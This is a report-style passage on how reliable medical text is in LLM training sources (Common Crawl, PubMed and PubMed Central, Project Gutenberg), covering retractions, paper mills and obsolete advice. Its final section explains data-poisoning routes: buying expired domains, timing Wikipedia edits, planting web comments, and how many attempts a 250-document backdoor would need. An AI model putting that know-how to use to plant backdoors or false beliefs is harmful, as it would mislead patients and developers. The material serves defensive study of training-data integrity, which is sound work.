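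In June 2026, Digital Content Next, a trade body for US publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. According to Tobitt, the trade body alleged that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed it was following removal instructions, but said much later that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it from doing so. In *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, the News/Media Alliance, another trade body, makes similar demands, including that Common Crawl remove content from its archive whenever a publisher asks. The two sides disagree about honesty and copyright, but Common Crawl's own explanation confirms that old files can still contain pages it has agreed to remove.

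The dispute may also change the mix of health text in future crawls. Common Crawl publishes a registry of website owners who have asked not to be crawled, which includes the BBC, the Associated Press, Reuters and, under a single entry, more than 900 news sites. Editors review these outlets' health reporting. If it disappears from new crawls while shops and personal blogs remain, the average health page in them will probably be less reliable. Common Crawl cites a 2025 paper in which respecting such requests had almost no effect on a model's general knowledge, but medical knowledge may depend more on a small number of good sources.

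If a hospital finds that someone has published false dosing advice under its name and that Common Crawl has copied the page, it can ask Common Crawl to hide the page and keep it out of later crawls, but the original file will still contain it. Even if Common Crawl found a way to delete the page, it would remain in any filtered version of the crawl that developers had already made.

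## Checking PubMed and PubMed Central: what is reviewed and what is not

The US National Library of Medicine assesses the journals that enter PubMed, whereas nobody checks what enters Common Crawl. The library does not assess individual articles, so it relies on authors, peer reviewers and later readers to catch mistakes in them.

### Three databases

PubMed contains more than 37 million references and abstracts, according to the National Library of Medicine. Its records come mainly from two databases, MEDLINE and PubMed Central, each with its own rules for what it includes.

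| Database | What it holds | Who decides what enters | What they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDLINE | References and abstracts from selected journals | The library, with advice from outside consultants | The journal's quality, judged partly from its recent articles |
| PubMed Central | Full articles and some preprints | The library for whole journals; funders' rules for many single articles | The journal, or the source of the article's funding |
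| PubMed | Records from MEDLINE, PubMed Central and a collection of books | Nobody separately | Nothing further |

Under the National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE Application and Evaluation Process*, a journal can apply to MEDLINE once it has been publishing for a year and has at least 40 peer-reviewed articles. At least two outside consultants, usually a scientist and a medical librarian, then look at articles from its last two years. The library's *Journal Selection for MEDLINE* lists questions they may consider, such as whether the study designs are sound, whether the data support the conclusions and whether the journal explains its peer review. The library makes the final decision. So experts read some of the articles, but only as a sample for judging the journal. After the journal is accepted, its supplier routinely sends new records to PubMed.

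PubMed Central holds 11.8 million articles, and 3,011 journals deposit everything they publish there, according to the National Library of Medicine. Journals already in MEDLINE generally need no further scientific review. Other journals have gone through a similar assessment by consultants since November 2014, according to the library's *Journal Selection for PMC*. These journals need only 25 peer-reviewed articles to apply.

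Some articles enter PubMed Central without any assessment of their journal, so they can come from journals that have not met the library's standards. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the library's parent agency, requires researchers to deposit papers from work it funds but doesn't dictate where they publish. The library also adds preprints, which are drafts that authors post online before peer review.

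According to its *Disclaimer*, the National Library of Medicine "does not review, evaluate, or judge the quality of individual articles" once it has selected a publication. It relies on publishers to find and correct problems. The NIH adds that the level of peer review varies and that some journals in PubMed aren't peer-reviewed.

An article from PubMed Central could be a trial in a leading journal, a paper from a journal that the National Library of Medicine has never assessed, or a draft that no reviewer has read. The Pile's labels don't distinguish between these, so a checker should find out how each article got into PubMed Central.

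### The end of the journal committee

Until 2025, the Literature Selection Technical Review Committee, a 15-member group that included scientists, advised the National Library of Medicine on MEDLINE. The library's *About the Literature Selection Technical Review Committee (LSTRC)* describes it as a federal advisory committee, founded in 1987, that met three times a year. Federal law required its members to represent a balance of viewpoints.

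The library ended the committee in 2025 and switched to consultants. That September, the National Library of Medicine (2025) announced that it was reviewing how it selects journals, to make the process more transparent and efficient while upholding its standards. The announcement doesn't mention the committee. A separate one-line notice on the library's MEDLINE application page records the committee's termination.

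Some of the concern about this change is political. In April 2025, the University of Exeter (2025) warned its researchers that library guidelines were "under review for potential modification in compliance with Administration directives". In October, Winker (2025), in *Open access (15) PubMed and PubMed Central (5)*, passed on a warning from the health researcher Hilda Bastian that the new system would make it much easier to politicise journal selection. The library's director can now reject the consultants' advice without having to replace committee members.

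Bastian also notes that PubMed Central had used consultants for years. The committee's advice wasn't binding either, so the library's formal power hasn't changed. But a director would probably find it easier to quietly overrule two consultants than a standing committee. Bastian warned of this risk but reported no interference. Any effect on training data would appear slowly, because most of the articles come from journals that the library accepted long ago.

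After a US federal government shutdown began on October 1, 2025, the BMJ's *PubMed is running on autopilot during shutdown* reported that PubMed's basic automated functions continued but that the National Library of Medicine had stopped adding new journals. Articles from existing journals kept arriving because that process needs few staff.

### How false medicine gets in

A paper mill is a business that sells researchers authorship of manuscripts, which often contain fabricated or stolen data. Many universities and hospitals reward staff for publishing, so the customers usually want a publication on their CV and have no interest in language models. Jennifer Byrne, a cancer researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem when papers from supposedly unconnected authors all promoted the same gene in different cancers and had very similar structures.

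Bradford's *Rising Retraction Rates* gives the best available minimum for paper-mill articles. Between 2016 and 2025, journals retracted 6,330 of them in the health and life sciences, about a fifth of all retractions in those fields. PubMed grew by more than a million papers a year over the same period, so known paper-mill articles make up less than 0.1% of the papers added. The true share must be higher, because this figure covers only papers that someone caught and a publisher agreed to retract. Byrne and Retraction Watch co-founder Ivan Oransky think journals need to retract more papers, though they expect unreliable papers to remain a small minority.

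Even the known papers far outnumber the 250 documents in Anthropic's backdoor experiment. But they cover many subjects, so they probably have little effect on most medical answers. They could have more effect on answers about a little-studied gene if a dozen fabricated papers make up most of a corpus's text about it.

**Weak and predatory journals.** A predatory journal takes authors' fees and provides little or no real peer review. Kwon's *Academics Raise Concerns About Predatory Journals on PubMed* describes researchers' worries that such journals had entered the index despite the library's controls. There is no good count of them, partly because people disagree about which journals qualify. Bastian reports that more than 2,700 journals are in PubMed Central but not in MEDLINE. This group is a rough guide to where to look, though most of the journals in it are presumably respectable.

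Journals that aren't predatory can also publish large numbers of bad papers. *2025 insights*, the annual report of the open retraction database RetractBASE, lists *PLOS ONE* as the journal with the most records, including 1,095 retracted articles. *PLOS ONE* is well known, and because it is one of the largest journals in the world, it isn't necessarily less reliable than a smaller journal with fewer retractions. *Heliyon*, an Elsevier journal, retracted 620 articles in 2025.

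The National Library of Medicine's *NIH Preprint Pilot* added more than 3,300 preprints about COVID-19 between June 2020 and June 2022. In January 2023 the library widened the programme to all NIH-supported research on four approved preprint servers, and it now adds preprints every week, so the total is probably much larger. These are drafts by real research groups, and many later appear in journals, sometimes with different conclusions. PubMed puts a prominent notice on each one that it hasn't been peer reviewed, but software that extracts only the article's text could easily leave the notice out.

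Chatbots sometimes make up references, and authors who use them to write papers don't always check. infoDOCKET's *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers in 2026 Shows Fabricated References* (2026) summarises an analysis in *The Lancet* led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. In 2023, one PubMed paper in 2,828 cited a paper that didn't exist. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. If PubMed adds 1.5 million papers this year, about 5,400 would have at least one invented reference at the latest rate.

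Naddaf and Quill (2026) report a higher rate in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*. *Nature* and the company Grounded AI screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025, and reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They found 65 with at least one reference to a publication that didn't seem to exist. That is about one in 62 of the whole sample, roughly seven times Topaz's rate for the same year. The *Nature* sample covered all subjects and included conference papers and book chapters, which may explain part of the gap. The *Nature* rate is probably an undercount, because nobody checked the other 3,900 or so publications by hand.

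A sentence supported by an invented reference can still be true. When the *International Dental Journal* corrected a reference that ChatGPT had garbled, an author said the error hadn't affected the paper's conclusions. But a fake reference can be a sign that someone fabricated the whole paper, and it can make a false claim look established, as when a paper in *Cureus*, since retracted, cited an invented disease.

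In the 1980s and 1990s, many observational studies suggested that hormone therapy after menopause protected women against heart disease. In 2002 a large randomised trial found no such protection. The earlier researchers had generally reported their data honestly, so journals had no reason to retract the papers. The abstracts are still in PubMed with no warning. A doctor knows to give the trial more weight, but pretraining includes no rule for doing so.

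Mistakes may well be the largest category, and they are the hardest to count. Retractions are a poor guide because journals retract more often for misconduct, which Bradford puts at 60% of retractions as of April 2026. Journals do retract for mistakes too. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) lists the retraction of the largest trial of the drug leucovorin for autism, after a reanalysis found errors and failed to replicate the results.

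### What happens when a journal retracts a paper

The National Library of Medicine's *Errata, Retractions, and Other Linked Citations in PubMed* sets out the procedure:

1. The journal publishes a notice stating that an author, the authors' institution or the editor is retracting the article.
2. The library links the notice to the article's PubMed record and gives the record the label "Retracted Publication". It uses the same label for fraud and for honest error.
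3. If PubMed Central has the full text, it marks the article in bold and links to the notice. The article itself stays in the archive.

Keeping the text makes sense for human readers, who can see both the article and the warning, but none of these steps changes copies already made for a training corpus. Suppose a developer copies PubMed Central in January 2024 and a journal retracts one of the papers in June 2025. Anyone who visits the article's page after that sees the warning, but the developer's snapshot still contains the article without it. A model trained on that snapshot in 2026 would learn from the retracted paper.

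A newer snapshot may not solve the problem. PubMed stores the retraction label in a separate field, and a developer who keeps only titles and abstracts may discard it. The retraction notice may also be in the corpus, but as a separate document, often only a few sentences long. A developer can check the corpus against a list of retractions, but the list goes out of date as soon as a journal retracts another paper.

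Smaller corrections are even easier to miss. If a journal corrects a dose in a table or retracts a single graph, the library counts that as an erratum and links it to the PubMed record. The abstract stays the same unless it contained the error.

The Retraction Watch database contained more than 63,000 retractions from all fields by February 2026. Bradford shows that retractions in health and the basic life sciences peaked at almost 8,000 in 2023, when the publisher Hindawi retracted thousands of paper-mill articles. The library's own count for fiscal year 2015 was 684, according to Retraction Watch's *Retractions rise to nearly 700 in fiscal year 2015* (2016). Journals still retract less than 1% of the biomedical papers published in any year. Oransky attributes the rise mainly to more people looking for problems, much as cancer screening finds more cancers.

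According to RetractBASE, there were 6,844 retraction notices in 2025, down 18.5% from 2024, though some may not have reached the databases yet. It lists only 1,473 retracted articles for 2025, most likely because it groups articles by the year they were published. If so, nearly four in five of the 2025 notices were for papers from earlier years.

Retraction delays vary widely between papers. In 2020, *The Lancet* took less than two weeks to retract a study of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 based on hospital data that nobody could verify. In February 1998, the same journal had published Andrew Wakefield's paper suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and it didn't retract the paper in full until February 2010. A snapshot from any of the 12 years in between would have contained the paper without a retraction label. By 2010 the claim had also spread to many news stories and web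 pages, which a retraction label in PubMed doesn't change.

### Do chatbots rely on retracted papers?

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) is the cleanest test of what models learn about retractions in training. Thelwall took 161 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online and had been retracted before October 2023. He gave each title and abstract to three models that anyone can download, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and asked whether the paper had been retracted. The models ran offline, so they couldn't look up the answer.

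| Model | Retracted papers it recognised, out of 161 |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 29 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 25 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) |

The test was meant to be easy, because the papers were well known and all three models had training data from at least nine months after the last retraction. All three recognised the same 14 papers, when fewer than one would be expected by chance, so they had learned about some retractions in training. Even when they recognised a retraction, they usually gave the wrong reasons for it. Given titles and abstracts from a large set of other papers, they rarely made false claims of retraction, with 28 against 48,803 correct answers.

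Thelwall asked only whether models recognised retracted papers. A model that fails to recognise one might still give patients sound advice, because it has learned from better studies on the same subject. When the models answered "no", the reason given was often that the abstract didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that they had only checked the text they were given for a warning. A differently worded question might have produced better answers.

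These models also could not identify bad papers by reading them. In a follow-up, Thelwall asked them whether published papers contained clear errors in their methods. For the journal *Healthcare*, they reported such errors in 86% to 99% of the papers on which they gave a clear verdict. Their answers would therefore do little to help a developer remove unreliable studies from a corpus.

Two other studies tested chatbots as people use them. *AI misuse of retracted literature* put 93 questions, each based on a retracted stem cell paper, to three chatbots. ChatGPT based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times, Grok 53 times and DeepSeek once. DeepSeek's count may be low because it was worse at finding the paper in question, rather than better at avoiding it. ChatGPT was the best at identifying the paper behind a question, which raises its count in a test like this.

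*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers. For each paper, it asked each tool for five things: an overview of the topic, relevant articles, a summary, whether the paper had been retracted, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five answers right for eight papers. Claude did so for seven, and Gemini and ChatGPT 4 for six each. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, three tools built for researchers, didn't get all five right for any paper.

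For anyone checking a corpus, the most useful result is that the research tools did poorly. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of them rely on fixed databases that don't regularly update from sources such as PubMed. If so, these tools can miss retractions issued after their data was collected, just as a training snapshot can. The general chatbots could look up a paper's current status, so their scores reflect live search as well as training. The sample was small, at fifteen papers, and the marking was strict. An answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without saying that it had been retracted counted as wrong. Developers have since replaced many of the models behind these tools, so the scores are out of date.

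There is less evidence for a model with a public corpus. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) shows a small Olmo 3 model answering confidently without properly accounting for a later revision or retraction. This is a single example, but outsiders could search the model's public corpus, Dolma 3, for the original paper and any notice of its retraction.

### Is PubMed a stable source?

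Alber and colleagues called PubMed "stable", which is fair if the worry is anonymous posting. Anyone can publish a web page in minutes, but a false article has to get through a journal before it reaches PubMed. That usually takes months and leaves a record of names, institutions and dates, so PubMed's provenance is much better than Common Crawl's. After publication, strangers can't edit the article the way they can edit a Wikipedia page.

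*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* gives PubMed as its example of a source moderated by peer review, but peer review offers limited protection against false articles. Reviewers judge a manuscript but don't usually repeat the experiment or inspect all the raw data, so a competent fabrication can pass. Some papers never get a genuine review. Fake peer review, in which authors or their accomplices arrange favourable reports, is the most common reason for retraction in RetractBASE and accounts for 16.6% of its records. Paper mills have also put false articles into the biomedical literature in bulk, for money. Someone who wanted to influence a model could presumably use the same service, although the known customers wanted publications.

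A false article may also influence a model more if it comes from PubMed than if it comes from a website. The Pile includes its PubMed subsets twice, so if an article's full text is in one subset and its abstract is in the other, its main claim could appear four times. The article could have even more influence on a model such as Meditron, which was trained on medical text last. Developers also build databases of medical facts from PubMed, so a false abstract can end up in a tool meant to catch false answers.

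The library defends itself by saying that it runs an archive and isn't a publisher. It could also hardly review every article. Spending one hour on each of 1.5 million papers a year would take 750 full-time reviewers, and an hour is not enough to detect careful fraud. Critics want the library to do more than warn readers. *Beyond disclaimers* (2024) argues that PubMed contains a growing amount of low-quality research and that the library should curate the database.

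Mark Hanson, an immunologist at the University of Exeter who also studies publishing, is less worried. He told Bradford that flawed papers should carry an editorial note but that retractions don't achieve much, because the scientific community "just moves on from bad studies". That may be true of specialists, who hear which results failed to hold up, but in a training corpus a study they have quietly abandoned looks the same as one they still trust.

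The National Library of Medicine's *Policies* for PubMed Central allow it to reassess a journal if the publisher ignores problems with articles or if credible concerns arise about quality. The library stops processing the journal's new articles during the review, and a journal that fails must wait two years before reapplying. If a publisher doesn't follow accepted industry practice, the library stops collecting all of that publisher's journals and refuses new applications for at least three years. The policies don't provide for removing articles already deposited, so a developer who downloads the archive can still get old articles from a journal that the library no longer accepts.

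## Checking Project Gutenberg: fixed books and obsolete medicine

Project Gutenberg's volunteers check that an electronic book matches the printed original. They don't check whether its contents are accurate, and they leave the author's mistakes in on purpose. Tampering seems unlikely. The bigger problem is that the medical advice in old books is often obsolete.

### How a book gets in

No editor chooses the books. A volunteer decides that the library should have one and does the work. Under Project Gutenberg's *Collection Development Policy*, almost any eligible work on any topic is welcome, including books with ideas that are "outdated, incorrect, offensive". Project Gutenberg's *Volunteers’ FAQ* describes the usual steps:

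1. The volunteer finds a printed book that the library doesn't have and scans it, or finds scans of the same edition online.
2. The volunteer obtains copyright clearance, usually by sending scans of the title page and its reverse to show that the book came out more than 95 years ago.
3. Software turns the scans into rough text.
4. Volunteers correct this text against the scans and format it.
5. A production volunteer, known as a "whitewasher", checks the files before the library posts the book.
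6. Readers report remaining errors, and volunteers correct the posted files.

According to Project Gutenberg, most of its new books now come through Distributed Proofreaders, a site where volunteers divide the work page by page. Each book goes through three rounds of proofreading and two of formatting before one person assembles the pages, writes Jeroen Hellingman, who has contributed more than 1,200 books (Distributed Proofreaders blog, 2026).

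The first rule in Distributed Proofreaders' *Proofreading Guidelines* (2025) is "Don't change what the author wrote!" According to the group's *Beginning Proofreaders' FAQs*, following it can mean ignoring "even errors of fact". Suppose a dose in a Victorian manual was meant to be 10 grains. If the software misreads a printed 10 as 40, a proofreader will probably notice and restore the 10. If the original printer set 40 by mistake, the proofreader should leave it, perhaps with a note for the person who assembles the book. Nobody in the process has the job of checking whether 10 grains was itself a dangerous dose.

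The whitewashers examine every submission, but Project Gutenberg's required checks cover valid code and conversion to e-reader formats. They don't include a medical review.

Careful transcription is still valuable to developers. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained only on text from before 1931. It reports that models trained on the output of conventional scanning software reached only 30% of the performance of models trained with the same computing budget on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Developers who want old books therefore have good reason to start with Project Gutenberg.

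### The 1919 cut-off

Alber and colleagues rated Project Gutenberg stable because it holds only literature from before 1919 and, they write, "it is impossible to deliberately corrupt" books that old.

The cut-off actually belongs to the *PG-19 Language Modelling Benchmark*, a dataset of 28,752 books that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made from Project Gutenberg in 2019. The last of these books was added to the library on February 10, 2019, according to *Did the Neurons Read your Book* (2023). Gao and colleagues used PG-19 for The Pile, so the date is right for that corpus. But the label is meant to hold for a fresh copy too, and a copy made from the live library today would include later books.

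In July 2026, for example, the library released a booklet by Smith (1929), *How to read and correct proof*. According to Standard Ebooks' *Collections Policy*, US copyright has generally expired on books published before January 1, 1931, and another year's books follow each January. Many American works from 1923 to the early 1960s are also in the public domain because nobody renewed their copyright. Project Gutenberg estimates that there are about a million of them. A family health guide from 1955 could therefore enter the library, and its advice would sound much more modern than that of a Victorian guide. The library also keeps some copyrighted works that living authors donated in its early decades, although it no longer accepts such donations.

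DeepMind advises against using PG-19 to train a general-purpose model because of the dated style and the biases in historical writing, but doesn't mention medicine. The Pile includes the dataset, partly because its style differs from that of modern books, and Kandpal and colleagues also used PG-19 for the Common Pile.

### Could someone change a book?

Volunteers frequently change Project Gutenberg's electronic files, even though the text of a book printed in 1861 is fixed. The site's *Public Domain eBook Submission How-To* says that fixes occur "many times over the lifetime of every eBook".

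Anyone can email a correction. According to Project Gutenberg's *Submitting Errata, Fixes and Bug Reports*, experienced contributors may send a whole corrected file when a book has many errors. The library encourages people to check their corrections against a scan but doesn't require it. It says the volunteers who handle these reports usually consult the person who produced the book, if they can reach them, and accept most reports.

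So it is too strong to call poisoning Project Gutenberg impossible. A false correction to a dose would look much like a real one, and a busy volunteer could accept it. But it would change only one passage in one old book, and anyone with a scan of the page could expose it. An attacker would have little reason to choose this route, since planting text on the web is much easier. Project Gutenberg's guidance on submissions and corrections describes no case of deliberate tampering, but this is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because the guidance isn't a record of security incidents.

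Copies held elsewhere are easier to change. PG-19 no longer receives corrections, but anyone can download it, edit it and upload the result under a similar name. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "pg19"* describes the version under DeepMind's account, while Hugging Face's *PG-19 Language Modelling Benchmark* is a copy that another user uploaded with almost the same description. The description gives no sign that anyone has altered the books, but it can't rule that out. If a copy did contain one altered dose, a developer would be unlikely to notice without comparing the files' hashes with those of DeepMind's originals.

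Comparing the copy with Project Gutenberg's current files would work less well, because one harmful change could easily go unnoticed among the many legitimate differences. DeepMind removed the licence text and replaced some offensive words with placeholders, and volunteers have continued to correct the library's files since 2019.

### Advice that used to be respectable

Isabella Beeton's *Book of Household Management* (1861), a Project Gutenberg book best known for its recipes, has a chapter of medical advice for homes that can't get a doctor in time. For the severe form of apoplexy, an old name for stroke, the chapter explains how to bleed the patient. Bloodletting doesn't treat a stroke, and losing blood can make a sick person worse. The drugs the chapter recommends keeping at home include calomel and blue pill, which both contain mercury, and laudanum, a solution of opium in alcohol.

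Florence Nightingale's *Notes on Nursing* (1859), also in the library, is harder to judge because much of it is still good advice. Nightingale told nurses to wash their hands often and let in fresh air. But she believed that smallpox could start in a crowded, stuffy room without anyone catching it from another person. She also suggested that children in clean, airy houses had a better chance of escaping measles. Ventilation does help limit the spread of measles, but a parent who relied on it instead of vaccination would leave a child unprotected.

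Even a perfect transcription of either book would contain all of this advice. Old books have no equivalent of a journal retraction. Removing *Notes on Nursing* from a corpus would also remove the sound advice in it.

Project Gutenberg supplies only a small part of the old text in some corpora. PG-19, a set of Project Gutenberg books, has about 2 billion words, and the historical books and periodicals in Common Corpus have about 550 billion, according to Langlais and colleagues. The Common Pile includes books from Project Gutenberg, pre-1929 books found through the HathiTrust catalogue, and more than 130,000 books from the Library of Congress. A checker who looks only at documents labelled "Gutenberg" could therefore miss most of a corpus's obsolete medicine.

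### How a model can tell that a book is old

A Project Gutenberg file begins with a header. The one for Smith's booklet gives 1929 as the year of original publication and July 27, 2026 as the release date. A model that reads the header along with the text can connect the text to these dates. But software that mistakes the release date for the publication date would make the booklet seem 97 years newer than it is.

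Developers often remove this information. Kandpal and colleagues strip Project Gutenberg's headers and footers, and PG-19 stores titles and dates in a separate file. Sometimes developers also cut parts of the book itself. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) removed details such as prices and publishers' addresses from title pages to keep modern information out of a historical model. This kind of cleaning can also remove evidence of a book's age.

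Even if a developer keeps the title page, most of the book may reach the model without it. The average PG-19 book has about 69,000 words, or roughly 92,000 tokens. Alber and colleagues trained models that process 2,048 tokens at a time, so a book of that length would fill about 45 passages, and only the first would include the title page. Many newer models process much longer passages, which reduces this problem.

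The language of a text usually gives some indication of its age. Distributed Proofreaders keeps old spellings such as "to-day", and few modern doctors write "apoplexy". In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to estimate a passage's publication date from its wording alone. A short remedy has fewer clues. "Take a teaspoonful in warm water before bed" could come from almost any decade. Levine and colleagues found that new scanning programs based on recent AI models tend to insert modern facts into old texts, which can also obscure these clues.

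A model can recognise that advice is out of date and still use it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models updated clinical guidelines and checked whether their recommendations changed to match. The small model Qwen3-4B recognised the revision in 90.8% of its responses but fully incorporated it in only 58.5%. For the strongest model, the gap was 20.1 percentage points. These models were given the new guideline, whereas a model answering from training alone has to recall both the advice and its date.

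### Do models repeat old advice?

The closest evidence comes from tests of medicine that has changed since 2000. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) took 512 questions on which medical reviews had changed their conclusions and asked eight models whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. The models gave the outdated answer 32% to 41% of the time. Random guessing among the three options would give the outdated answer a third of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the models had learned old conclusions.

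*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Each of its 721 questions offered one current recommendation, one outdated recommendation, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1% of the time and one of the two wrong answers 2.9% of the time. Most of its mistakes were therefore outdated recommendations, although some of the difference may be because a real recommendation sounds more plausible than an invented one. The other 13 models chose the outdated recommendation between 8% and 27% of the time.

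Guan and colleagues also asked the models what earlier guidelines had recommended, giving the year in the question. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level for current guidelines. The models had apparently not reliably learned which advice belonged to which year.

None of these questions concerns advice as old as Beeton's. The outdated guidelines date from 2001 to 2025 and are worded almost identically to current ones. Vladika and colleagues suggest that models learn older studies more strongly because people have had more time to discuss them online, and they found that the titles of older reviews appeared more often in Dolma. Bloodletting is far older, but people who write about it now usually treat it as history, and a general corpus contains a lot of modern text about strokes.

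Underwood and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that modern text pulls a model away from old ideas. They compared two models with the same design, talkie and a twin trained on FineWeb's web pages. Both had to fill gaps in passages from 1831 to 1930, and each question stated the period. Talkie gave the authentic wording a higher probability than any of the wrong or too modern alternatives 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the twin. The test covered many subjects and wasn't designed to measure medical advice.

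Obsolete remedies are probably a small risk in a model trained mainly on recent web pages, at least for conditions that modern writers discuss often. The risk should be higher for obscure complaints and for models trained on a large share of old text. Common Corpus is an obvious place to look for such remedies, and it records the year of each document, so a developer could separate the old medical texts before training.

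## Estimating how much planted text reaches the training set

Text planted on the web can affect a model's training only if a crawler copies the page, the extraction software keeps the planted text and the filters keep the document. By the best available estimate, a comment aimed at a randomly chosen web page has about a one in 750 chance of reaching the training set. The chance is low, but an attacker can use a program to post many comments.

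### Expired links and timed edits

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined this assumption and found two cases in which an attacker could be fairly sure of changing the data.

One involved image datasets published as lists of links. LAION-400M, for example, gives the web addresses and captions of about 400 million images, and each user downloads the images from the original websites. But domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired name can put a different image at the old address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or in COYO-700M, a similar dataset. COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day it came out, because some of the domains had expired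 during the nearly a year its makers spent collecting it.

To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already used the method, but found none. The one suspicious domain in an older dataset belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

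Buying expired domains matters less for medical text. Common Crawl distributes stored copies of pages, so someone who buys a clinic's old domain can't change the copies it already has. They could still publish false advice at the clinic's address, and a later crawl might copy it.

The other case was Wikipedia. Developers usually train on the official copies that the Wikimedia Foundation releases. In 2022 the foundation copied the English edition twice a month, taking the articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about half an hour when it would copy most of them. Volunteers undo many bad edits within minutes, but about a third of the edits they undo last more than an hour. Carlini and colleagues therefore estimated that an attacker could have got false edits into the official copies of 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and they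 expect that bans and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below that figure.

Some of these weaknesses now have fixes. The makers of six image datasets have published a hash of each image, and the most popular download tool can now discard any image that doesn't match. But a strict check also discards images that have changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Most of the mismatched images had probably changed harmlessly.

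For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day so that volunteers could correct it before release. They estimated that volunteers would catch 90% of bad edits within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes. The Wikimedia Foundation has released copies only once a month since January 2026, according to its plan *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), and has introduced a new set of files to replace some of the old ones. Fewer copies give an attacker fewer opportunities, but the plan mentions neither random order nor a delay for corrections.

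### Following a comment into the corpus

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues looked at the rest of the web, where an attacker can't know which pages will end up in a corpus. They studied comments because many websites let strangers add text to their pages. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

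Each probability applies only to pages that passed the previous step, so researchers can measure each step separately and see where most of the text is lost.

Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They didn't post anything on real websites, which could have harmed the sites or their readers. Instead, they replaced comments in the stored pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the extraction tool and filters used for Dolma 3. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the filters kept 5.5% of the pages containing them. Applied to 100,000 crawled pages, their results look like this:

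| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes simple rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The inclusion probability is therefore about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

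The planted text caused few of the losses: 7.2% of the pages passed the filters with their original comments, and 5.5% passed with planted ones. The filters evaluate whole pages, and 37 words are usually a small part of a page, so a false claim about a drug can pass because it appears below a well-written article. Graf and colleagues also had a language model reword planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but survival did not increase significantly, probably for the same reason.

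They compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% to show that comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia contains. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but Wikipedia's figure is its actual share of the finished collection, while the figure for comments is a share of crawled pages. The comment figure also assumes that someone has planted text on every page with comments, which no attacker could do.

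### How many attempts an attacker would need

If each attempt to plant a document succeeds with probability p, getting n documents into the corpus takes n/p attempts on average. In Anthropic's experiment, 250 documents were enough for a backdoor. Planting that many would take about 190,000 pages at p = 0.13%, or about 167,000 at the introduction's figure of 0.15%.

Most of those attempts would fail immediately because only about 6,500 of the 190,000 pages would have comments. An attacker who could identify these pages beforehand would need to post thousands of comments rather than hundreds of thousands. Graf and colleagues consider even the larger number feasible with automated software.

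The same calculation works for numbers other than 250. If planting a false belief about a common disease took 10,000 surviving documents, the attacker would need to try about 7.7 million pages, of which about 260,000 would have comments.

### What happens to advertisements and rewritten text

Buying space through an advertising network is probably an easier way to put text on other people's websites, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run it.

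Graf and colleagues then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that does run the code. Most of the slots filled, but usually with a separate embedded page whose text doesn't become part of the main page. About 6% contained text that a crawler could read. That text consisted of automatic topic suggestions and stray computer code, and none of it came from an advertiser.

This result covers only advertisements that networks place automatically. A sponsored article praising a supplement is part of the page's ordinary text, so this test gives no evidence that extraction would remove it. Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles because a website's owner normally approves them, which makes them hard to place in large numbers.

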